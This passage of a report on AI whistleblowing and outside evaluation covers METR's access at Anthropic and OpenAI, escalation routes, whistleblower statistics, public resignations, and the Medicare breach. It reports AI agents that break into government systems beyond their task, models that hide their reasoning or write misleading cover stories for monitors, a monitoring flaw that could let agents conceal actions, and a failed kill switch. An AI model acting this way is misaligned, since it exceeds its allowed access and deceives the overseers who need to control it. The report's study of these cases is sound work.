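An employee runs much less risk if the company has already told its staff what they may share. Anthropic did this on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The permission excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

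So far, METR is the only evaluator with this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

OpenAI had given evaluators deep access twice that summer, on more restrictive terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices for a pilot to test the company's monitoring of AI agents. The researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

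| | OpenAI, Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI, monitoring pilot | Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two from METR, plus Greenblatt on contract | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Time | Six days on site | 21 July to 11 August | Ongoing |
| Access | Logs of the agents' behaviour; no queries to the model | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams |
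| What the public gets | A detailed report | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's findings, which Anthropic can't veto |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove most non-public information, and METR could comment on their importance | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose this independently | Only narrow, agreed categories, and METR may dispute them publicly |

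The terms on redactions matter because a reader can't judge a report without knowing whether the developer removed something important. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with an assurance that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. In the monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently reveal redactions, and they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The pilot took place before Sam Altman promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access, so it may not reflect what OpenAI will offer next. METR and Redwood published the summary on 22 October, after the dismissals, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI will keep working with METR, as the three researchers had urged.

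Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures would have mattered in Balesni's case, because he was worried about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. An Anthropic employee with the same worry couldn't describe the design to METR. The company considers this information especially likely to leak, which is a fair concern because a competitor could use a good design immediately. METR could still test whether a model's written reasoning is readable and matches its behaviour without knowing how the model is built. But that test would come after the company had built the model, which the employee may have wanted to prevent.

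Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The scheme is weaker than this comparison suggests, because a bank can't choose its examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, but CNA reports that some experts worry about developers picking their own reviewers. CNA also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

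### Who hears the evaluator's warning?

An evaluator may find something serious that the developer ignores. The public report on METR's March 2026 assessment at Anthropic described no formal procedure for this. Charnock and colleagues propose escalating such findings in steps:

1. The evaluator reports to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must oversee the company's response.
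2. If the problem is especially serious or the company doesn't resolve it, the evaluator goes to an independent oversight body. This could be the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. In exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

A single executive may have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to act on it, so the evaluator needs a way to escalate past that person. An oversight body is useful only if it is independent and can order changes. Charnock and colleagues want companies to adopt the first two steps now. They expect the third to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because a developer that fears a report to the government can refuse to let evaluators in. They also leave open how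 serious a finding must be before it moves up, which evaluators and developers would probably argue about most.

Legislation could make it harder to refuse. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. An annual audit would be little use to someone with only ten days to act, though it might mean an auditor already knows the company when a concern comes up.

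These steps are for evaluators' findings, but they could also help an employee. Charnock and colleagues note that staff who talk to an evaluator may mention worries they haven't raised with management. They list this as a difficulty for the developer, but it may be the main reason a worried employee would talk to an evaluator. If the evaluator confirms the problem, it can reach the board as the evaluator's own finding, without going through the compliance team and perhaps without the employee's name. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make this easier. Without privacy, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places where evaluators can't see them.

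Evaluators who hear such concerns also need protection. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators' contracts preserve whistleblowing rights and exempt reports to the authorities from confidentiality. This would help fill a gap in the federal bill, which doesn't clearly cover an evaluator's staff.

An embedded evaluator's remit may also be too narrow. Charnock and colleagues recommend that it cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security limits on those agents, and alignment. None of these would cover the risk that a model's published weights might help someone grow a virus.

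### What the researcher can ask for

The mid-sized company in the ten-day example probably has no embedded evaluator. When writing to the safety team on day three, the researcher can still suggest an outside one by asking, "Could we ask SecureBio to look at this before the weights go out?" An evaluator starting from scratch would struggle to finish in a week, since even the limited inquiry at OpenAI took six days on site instead of the planned two. The researcher should therefore ask for a hold on the release at the same time.

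If the company agrees, the researcher should get the permission in writing before sending anything. It should state:

- which person at the evaluator the researcher may talk to, and about which project
- which facts and documents the researcher may share
- which channel to use, and whether to keep the messages
- who at the company will receive the evaluator's answer, and by what date.

OpenAI and its former researchers are still arguing about what the researchers shared and how they shared it. A two-paragraph email might have prevented much of that, though writing one may seem fussy between people who trust each other.

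If the company refuses, the researcher can still ask an evaluator general questions, such as what a good test of a model's practical help with viruses would measure and how long it would take. These questions reveal nothing about the model as long as the researcher doesn't hint at an upcoming release, for example by mentioning a deadline. A researcher who decides that an outsider must hear the confidential facts should first ask a lawyer about going to a regulator instead, because the law is more likely to protect that disclosure. A regulator may also be able to demand the test results, which an evaluator could only request.

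## What happens when researchers go public?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines the cases of 30 well-known whistleblowers to help governments design a reporting office for AI. Most of the whistleblowers eventually took their concern outside the organisation, and more than half suffered retaliation.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news articles and academic work. They gave a range when the sources didn't answer a question clearly. For example, they are confident that 17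 of the 30 people suffered retaliation but couldn't determine whether three others did, so they put the retaliation rate at 57–67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
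| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |

Motives overlapped, and at least a third of the whistleblowers also seem to have had a grudge. A company may therefore be correct that a whistleblower has a grudge, even when the whistleblower is right about the danger. Only 20–33% were complicit in what they reported. That fits poorly with Michael Davis's claim that whistleblowers are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal, although someone can be involved in a project without sharing the blame for it.

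Only four people sought anonymity. All four had it at first, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

### Why these are not an ordinary researcher's odds

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports, and mostly famous ones. It is likely to miss cases in which a manager listened and quickly fixed the problem, because those rarely become widely known.

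Suppose, for example, that 1,000 employees each raise a concern. Managers deal quietly with 900 of the concerns and retaliate against 5% of the people who raised them. The other 100 cases reach the newspapers, and 60% of those employees suffer retaliation. Anyone who studies only the cases in the newspapers will find a retaliation rate of 60%, but the rate for all 1,000 employees is about 10%.

The bias could also run the other way. The lists leave out people, probably many, who lost their jobs and never got anyone to listen, and these people may have fared worse than the famous ones. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. These figures suggest that few tips end in a public victory, though they aren't a success rate, because many awards concern older tips and a useful tip may not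 qualify for one.

Thirty cases is also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all whistleblowers, a 60% retaliation rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. A researcher can reasonably conclude that retaliation is common among people whose disclosures become famous, but can't use the table to estimate their own risk.

### Most people report more than once

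People rarely go straight to the press. *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2019) examines 868 cases from a British advice line. People generally raised their concerns at least twice inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all, and they tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. Beri and Baker's whistleblowers moved outwards in the same way, but half of them started outside, which is probably another sign of how unusual famous cases are.

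Repeated reporting can be hard on the person doing it. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study in which Kesselheim and colleagues looked at 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies. Half of them had stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

Most of the wrongdoing in the 30 cases was continuing, and where Beri and Baker knew when it ended, it had typically lasted about three years. Someone who discovers a fraud of that length can try a manager first and a regulator months later. The researcher in the ten-day example has one week to approach the people most whistleblowers try one after another.

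### Five ways to speak in public

AI staff used several public routes in 2026. The entries below on costs and on what outsiders can check are mostly judgement.

| Route | What it reveals | What it costs the speaker | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public resignation | One insider's opinion, and how strongly they hold it | The job, unvested equity and access to colleagues | The speaker's career and what they gave up |
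| Essay after leaving | A longer argument, often with examples | Much the same | Any incident in the essay that is already public |
| Collective letter by serving staff | How many people share a view | Usually little for each signatory | The number of signatories and any names |
| Recorded testimony | The speaker's account in their own words | A lasting record of their face or voice | Who is speaking, if they give a name |
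| Anonymous sourcing | Events and arguments inside the company | Dismissal, if investigators find the source | Very little |

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he called for more coordination between laboratories and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

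He revealed almost nothing confidential. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He barely fits Near and Miceli's definition of a whistleblower, because he disclosed an opinion about where the industry was heading rather than any particular wrongdoing.

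Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have had to stay for two more before any of his equity vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, and a slowdown would probably have reduced its value, so it's hard to see a financial motive for his warning.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because by September the public had turned against data centres. He also describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether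 or not it's true. A large audience is therefore not evidence that Coxon was right, and the next researcher to resign can't count on having one.

Researchers who speak publicly can also be misreported. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes a reply to Coxon from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In it, Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at ">10%". The next day, a CNN article carried in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reported the figure as *under* 10%.

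### Did Coxon change company leaders' minds?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him. The timing alone does not show that Coxon's resignation influenced the three chief executives.

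The evidence on what happens when researchers go public is thin. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) finds that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, repeated the diagnosis of Coxon, a researcher who had resigned, almost point by point but never named him. Amodei gave two other reasons for his change of mind: AI models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) also describes these reasons. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

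The idea of pacing also predated Coxon's post. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at several AI companies had published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei's title is nearly the same. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had also warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

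Coxon may still have affected when Amodei published his essay or how bluntly he wrote it. Executives have an obvious reason not to credit an employee who has just quit, and Amodei had certainly noticed Coxon. According to NewsBricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed. He added that Coxon had criticised the industry and not Anthropic specifically, although Coxon's post said neither company was acting responsibly. Dated drafts of the essay would help to settle whether Coxon influenced it.

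His effect on colleagues is much clearer. Hubinger's post begins with "Jacob is correct here", and two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed his account. All three still worked at Anthropic. Politicians also responded quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". But the federal government's main response that month was a document in which six companies promised to police themselves, and it followed Amodei's essay as well as Coxon's post.

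### An essay, a letter and a recording

David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI, left the company after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument. Robinson thinks OpenAI guarantees failures by waiting for safety problems to appear before fixing them. He cites the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which use several layers of protection so that no single fault causes a disaster.

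Robinson's essay gives readers more to check than Coxon's post does, because they can look up the incidents and judge whether a nuclear operator would have tolerated them. It is less clear what the essay changed. OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, before the essay appeared, so the essay didn't prompt that decision.

The people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter gave up much less, because they kept their jobs. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories and KSL nearly 1,400, compared with 13 for the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. The signatories include company founders, so a manager would find it hard to punish everyone who signed. But a letter that over a thousand people can agree on is unlikely to mention a specific model or skipped test.

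Of all the public actions in 2026, this letter is perhaps the most likely to have shaped what company leaders later said, because it used the language of pacing two months before Amodei and Altman did. But some of those leaders had signed it, so they may have already changed their minds before it came out. The letter also didn't lead to the regulation its signatories wanted. In September, KSL still described federal rules as "far off".

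Recorded testimony, the format of the website frominside.ai, gives a speaker more time than a news quotation and lets viewers judge the speaker's tone and hesitation. It suits someone whose argument takes ten minutes to explain. But a speaker who later finds a mistake can't correct every copy, and colleagues may recognise the speaker's voice even if the recording hides their face. The word "testimony" also doesn't mean that the speaker was under oath.

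### The anonymous sources of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

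These claims are far more specific than Coxon's and, if true, far more alarming. But an outsider can't check them, and Mills doesn't say how many employees "many" means. Two dozen sources are also weaker evidence if they all read the same test results.

In their replies, the companies neither confirmed nor denied that staff are worried. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

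Lawmakers reacted the same day. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wanted the public to "hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it indefensible to leave the matter until next year. If Congress invites the employees to speak, they will have to decide whether to give up the anonymity that made them willing to talk.

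Two other events happened close enough to the article to look like results of it. In premarket trading that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports the fall without attributing it to the article, and Casar's post mentions major news about Nvidia from the day before, which could also have moved AI shares. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, and Lotz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* reported that Anthropic had delayed training. Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Mills about delays to a recent model's pretraining, so if this was the same delay, it began before her article came out.

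### GPT-4chan

Researchers also go public about releases by people outside their own organisation. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He had made it by further training GPT-J, an openly available language model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He let bots running the model post thousands of messages on the board without telling the board's users, and he published the weights on Hugging Face.

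Other researchers objected within days. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads. Later that month, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model as irresponsible, and several hundred people signed it. The signatories accepted that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, for instance to detect such text. Kilcher described the bots as a prank and challenged his critics to name anyone the model had harmed.

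Hugging Face had already blocked downloads of GPT-4chan when the statement appeared, so the signatories can't have caused this, though earlier critics may well have. People who had copied the weights passed them on through file-sharing networks and the Internet Archive. The statement probably did more to show other researchers what their profession would not accept than to limit the model's use.

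The critics had an easier task than an AI company's employee would. The model, the video and the bots' posts were all public, so the critics could judge the release without revealing confidential information, and Kilcher wasn't their employer.

### Three objections to going public

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon offered no proof and no examples that regulators could act on. She would have liked emails, screenshots or a project that someone could shut down. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who expects such general warnings to increase public fear and lead to "terrible policy".

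This is a fair criticism of Coxon's post as evidence but less fair to Coxon himself, because publishing internal emails would probably have breached his confidentiality agreement, and he didn't claim to have seen a particular cover-up. By agreeing, Hubinger corroborated only that senior people at Anthropic take the risk of extinction seriously, not that they are right. Forlini herself thinks a vague warning can be useful if it helps others speak. A researcher who wants a specific outcome, such as a test before day ten, needs to give specifics, and the safest place to do that is a confidential report.

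People who resign also give up their influence inside the company. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in OpenAI's thinking, but that the company's speed made this next to impossible. Coxon probably had little influence to lose after four months in a fairly junior job. A head of safety who can block a release would lose a great deal, and their successor may be more compliant. Hubinger and the signatories of the July letter avoided this problem by speaking out without resigning. But people who stay risk being dismissed, as the three researchers at OpenAI were, whatever the true reason.

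The harm to trust is harder to measure. Joshua Achiam's prediction that product teams would shut out safety staff applies most strongly to anonymous leaks, because nobody knows which colleague talked. A named resignation that reveals no secrets gives a product team much less reason to be wary. Staff can also lose trust in executives. Several of Mills's sources felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who believe that are more likely to call a reporter. A company that answers internal concerns quickly and gives its reasons would reduce the motive for leaking but not eliminate it, since some people will disagree with any answer.

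### Going public on day eight

Suppose that by day eight nobody has answered the researcher in the ten-day example. Resigning as Coxon did would protect the company's secrets, but it wouldn't tell anyone which model to worry about, so the company would probably release the weights on schedule. An essay would take too long to write and publish. To get signatures for a letter, the researcher would have to explain the problem to each colleague, who might reasonably ask why the safety team hadn't told them.

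A disclosure has little chance of stopping the release unless it names the model and the missing test, but a disclosure that specific is also the most likely to get the researcher fired and the least likely to have legal protection. A researcher who calls a reporter anonymously might not stay anonymous for long if only a dozen people have opened the list of training data. The figures from Beri and Baker can't be used to estimate how likely the company is to retaliate, but they are a good reason to speak to a lawyer before calling.

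After day ten, anyone can download the model, so a biosecurity organisation such as SecureBio can test it without the company's permission. The researcher could suggest this without mentioning the virology papers or the skipped test, ideally after checking with a lawyer that making the suggestion is safe. If the tests show that the model is dangerous, the testers can ask the host to block further downloads, as Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan.

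## How can a disclosure become an international incident?

Once the teammate in the ten-day example publishes the weights, people in any country can download them. If the model does help someone grow a dangerous virus, the first victims may live on another continent. Their government will ask who at the company knew about the missing test and why nobody passed on a warning.

### Five steps from a disclosure to a dispute

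A disclosure can turn into a dispute between states in five steps:

1. The disclosed fact touches another state's people, computer systems or security.
2. That state learns of it late, or from the press.
3. It holds the developer's government responsible.
4. Its officials publicly demand answers.
5. Rival states adjust their own AI programmes.

Many disclosures never get past the first step, and the later steps can come in a different order. An internal warning that stops a dangerous release prevents the first step. Once that step has happened, notifying foreign governments earlier can make the most difference at the second. A government that hears from the developer within days can repair its systems and treat the matter as an accident. If it learns from a newspaper instead, it has to explain to voters why it didn't know, and the easiest explanation is that foreigners hid it. Once ministers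 have taken a public position, notifying them adds little, though frank answers may shorten the dispute.

The affected state often has a weak legal case for blaming the developer's government, because under international law a state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct. But a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. If a researcher had warned an American regulator and the regulator had done nothing, a foreign government could more easily argue that the US government knew of the danger.

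Rivals' reactions are hard to predict. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two countries' shared alarm about the model led to quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. China could have just sped up its own work instead, though a government can do both at once.

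### The Medicare case

The closest publicly known case to such a dispute in AI is OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI, rather than a whistleblower, told the Australians about the breach, but not until 12 weeks after it happened.

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

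Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. In Australian time, the delay breaks down like this:

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's review of old test and training runs found the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
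| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The prime minister's office and several others |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the breach until 19 September.

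By then some officials were worried that OpenAI would go public first. A security manager at Services Australia wrote that he would ask the company not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

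On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the Australians might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

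The 29 days when only OpenAI knew about the breach caused the most avoidable damage. If OpenAI had called ministers and the national cyber agency in mid-August, the portal would have gone offline a month sooner, and Albanese would have had little to complain about except the breach itself, which his own government thought minor. Emailing the same inbox sooner would have fixed only part of the problem, because the warning took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical people. When another agent broke into a New South Wales government system that autumn, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours.

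An employee who disliked the delay could have helped during those 29 days by asking who would tell the Australians and when, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone did.

Australia publicly complained about OpenAI, not the United States government, so the dispute apparently never reached the third step. Australia is an American ally that wants investment from American AI companies, and the stolen data was of little interest. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, investigators in Beijing might have taken it for an American intelligence operation and dismissed an explanation 12 weeks later as an excuse.

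### Li Wenliang's message

In medicine, one insider's private message has crossed a border and changed what another government did, but no such case is yet known in AI.

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told an online group of his former medical-school classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS. He wanted them to warn their families but asked them not to share the message. Within hours, screenshots showing his name were circulating on the Chinese internet. Li was slightly wrong, because the illness came from a new virus related to SARS. That evening he corrected himself, saying laboratories were still identifying the type of virus.

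Four days later the police made him sign a statement saying that he had spread falsehoods and disturbed public order. He went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February 2020. In March, after an official investigation, the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised.

Li meant his warning for about 150 classmates, but it reached another government in roughly a day. In the early hours of 31 December, an official at Taiwan's disease control agency saw his messages on a Taiwanese internet forum. Taiwan began inspecting flights from Wuhan that day and wrote to the World Health Organization (WHO) to ask about the outbreak.

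The diplomatic dispute came later, in April 2020, when Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic. In May China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley, saying they were a response to unfair pricing. The way officials treated Li gave China's critics a simple and damaging example of a warning being silenced, but his message didn't cause the dispute, since the virus would have spread without it.

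Earlier official notice could have changed a lot in this case, for both public health and diplomacy. The International Health Regulations, already in force at the time, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency. No comparable worldwide duty exists for AI incidents.

Li's experience also suggests that the researcher should write even a message to trusted colleagues as if a foreign official might read it. If a claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, as Li's first mention of SARS did, the researcher can easily correct it within the group, but correcting it is almost impossible once screenshots spread. Staying silent can also do harm. Many foreign scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and none alerted a Chinese authority in time.

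### Edward Snowden's disclosures

Edward Snowden was a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). From June 2013, newspapers published classified documents he had copied, which described surveillance of ordinary people and foreign leaders. Governments reacted to these and related reports for years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2013 | The Bolivian president's plane lands in Vienna after European countries close their airspace to it over a false rumour that Snowden is aboard |
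| 1 August 2013 | Russia grants Snowden temporary asylum |
| 7 August 2013 | President Obama cancels a meeting with Vladimir Putin in Moscow, partly over the asylum |
| 17 September 2013 | Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, postpones a state visit to Washington |
| 24 October 2013 | Germany summons the American ambassador over reports that the NSA monitored Chancellor Merkel's phone |
| 18 November 2013 | Indonesia recalls its ambassador from Australia, whose spies had targeted the Indonesian president's phone |
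| 18 December 2013 | The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on digital privacy that Brazil and Germany proposed |
| 6 October 2015 | The EU's highest court strikes down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States |

The dispute over Snowden's disclosures went through all the steps quickly, though the rivals changed their diplomacy and surveillance law more visibly than any weapons programme. It also hurt countries with no connection to his employer, such as Bolivia.

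Earlier notice would not have helped much at the second step. OpenAI could have told Australia about an accident, but the United States could hardly have told Germany that it was listening to the chancellor's calls and expected to continue. When the disclosed fact is a deliberate policy, a government can avoid the dispute only by changing the policy, and someone inside would have to persuade it to do so. Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA disputes this and released a single email in which he asked a question about the law.

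Some of the effects of Snowden's disclosures were good. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection had been illegal. American prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

A researcher who learned that a company was secretly helping its government attack foreign networks would face a problem much like Snowden's. The missing biology test is more like the Medicare breach, because nobody wants the harm and an early warning helps everyone.

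### The leaked memo in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario about how advanced AI might develop. The leak it depicts is the best-known attempt to imagine an AI disclosure becoming an international crisis, but it isn't evidence of what would happen.

In the scenario, safety researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. Someone leaks their memo, and in October 2027 it reaches the front page of The New York Times under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Allied governments realise that the United States has been showing them obsolete models. European leaders accuse Washington of creating a rogue AI and demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House responds by putting officials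 on a committee that oversees the company. The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee keeps using Agent-4.

The allies' anger is believable, since Australia was angry about a far smaller secret. It's less clear that one memo would unite so many governments within weeks. After the anonymous warnings about unreleased models in November 2026, the quick reactions reported in the news came from American lawmakers. Foreign governments might react more strongly to a leaked document than to anonymous quotations, but there has not yet been a real case to test this.

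In the scenario, earlier notice to allies about Agent-4 would have had to come from the White House. Telling them in September would probably have led to a private argument instead of a public one, but it would also have given more people the chance to leak.

### When the information is secret, or the recipient is foreign

Most of the researcher's legal risks in the ten-day example involve their job and contract. Criminal law matters more if the material is classified or export-controlled, or if the recipient is a foreign authority.

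| What the researcher sends | To an American regulator | To the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has run the biology test" | Protected if it meets a whistleblower law's conditions | Little criminal risk, but probably no American protection from dismissal |
| A trade secret | Federal immunity if sent in confidence, solely to report a suspected breach of law | That immunity doesn't apply |
| Export-controlled technical details | Usually not an export, though the recipient's nationality can matter | May need a licence |
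| Classified information | A crime unless the recipient may receive it | A crime unless the government has authorised it |

Disclosing classified material carries the greatest risk. The Espionage Act of 1917 forbids giving national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, and each offence can bring up to ten years in prison. Courts have not accepted a good motive as a defence. Giving such information to a foreign government, with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help the other country, can be punished by life in prison or death. Someone with a security clearance should take a concern to an inspector general or, through a set procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress. Only a minority of AI staff handle classified material, but that minority grows as companies do more military work.

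**Export controls** apply to information as well as goods. Emailing controlled technical information abroad counts as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen who works in the same building. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Chip designs and some methods for producing dangerous viruses can be controlled technology, but ordinary facts about a company's conduct are not. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would also have controlled the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule.

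Export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. The teammate could therefore publish a model without a licence, while the researcher might need one to send a foreign official some of the same technical details privately before the release.

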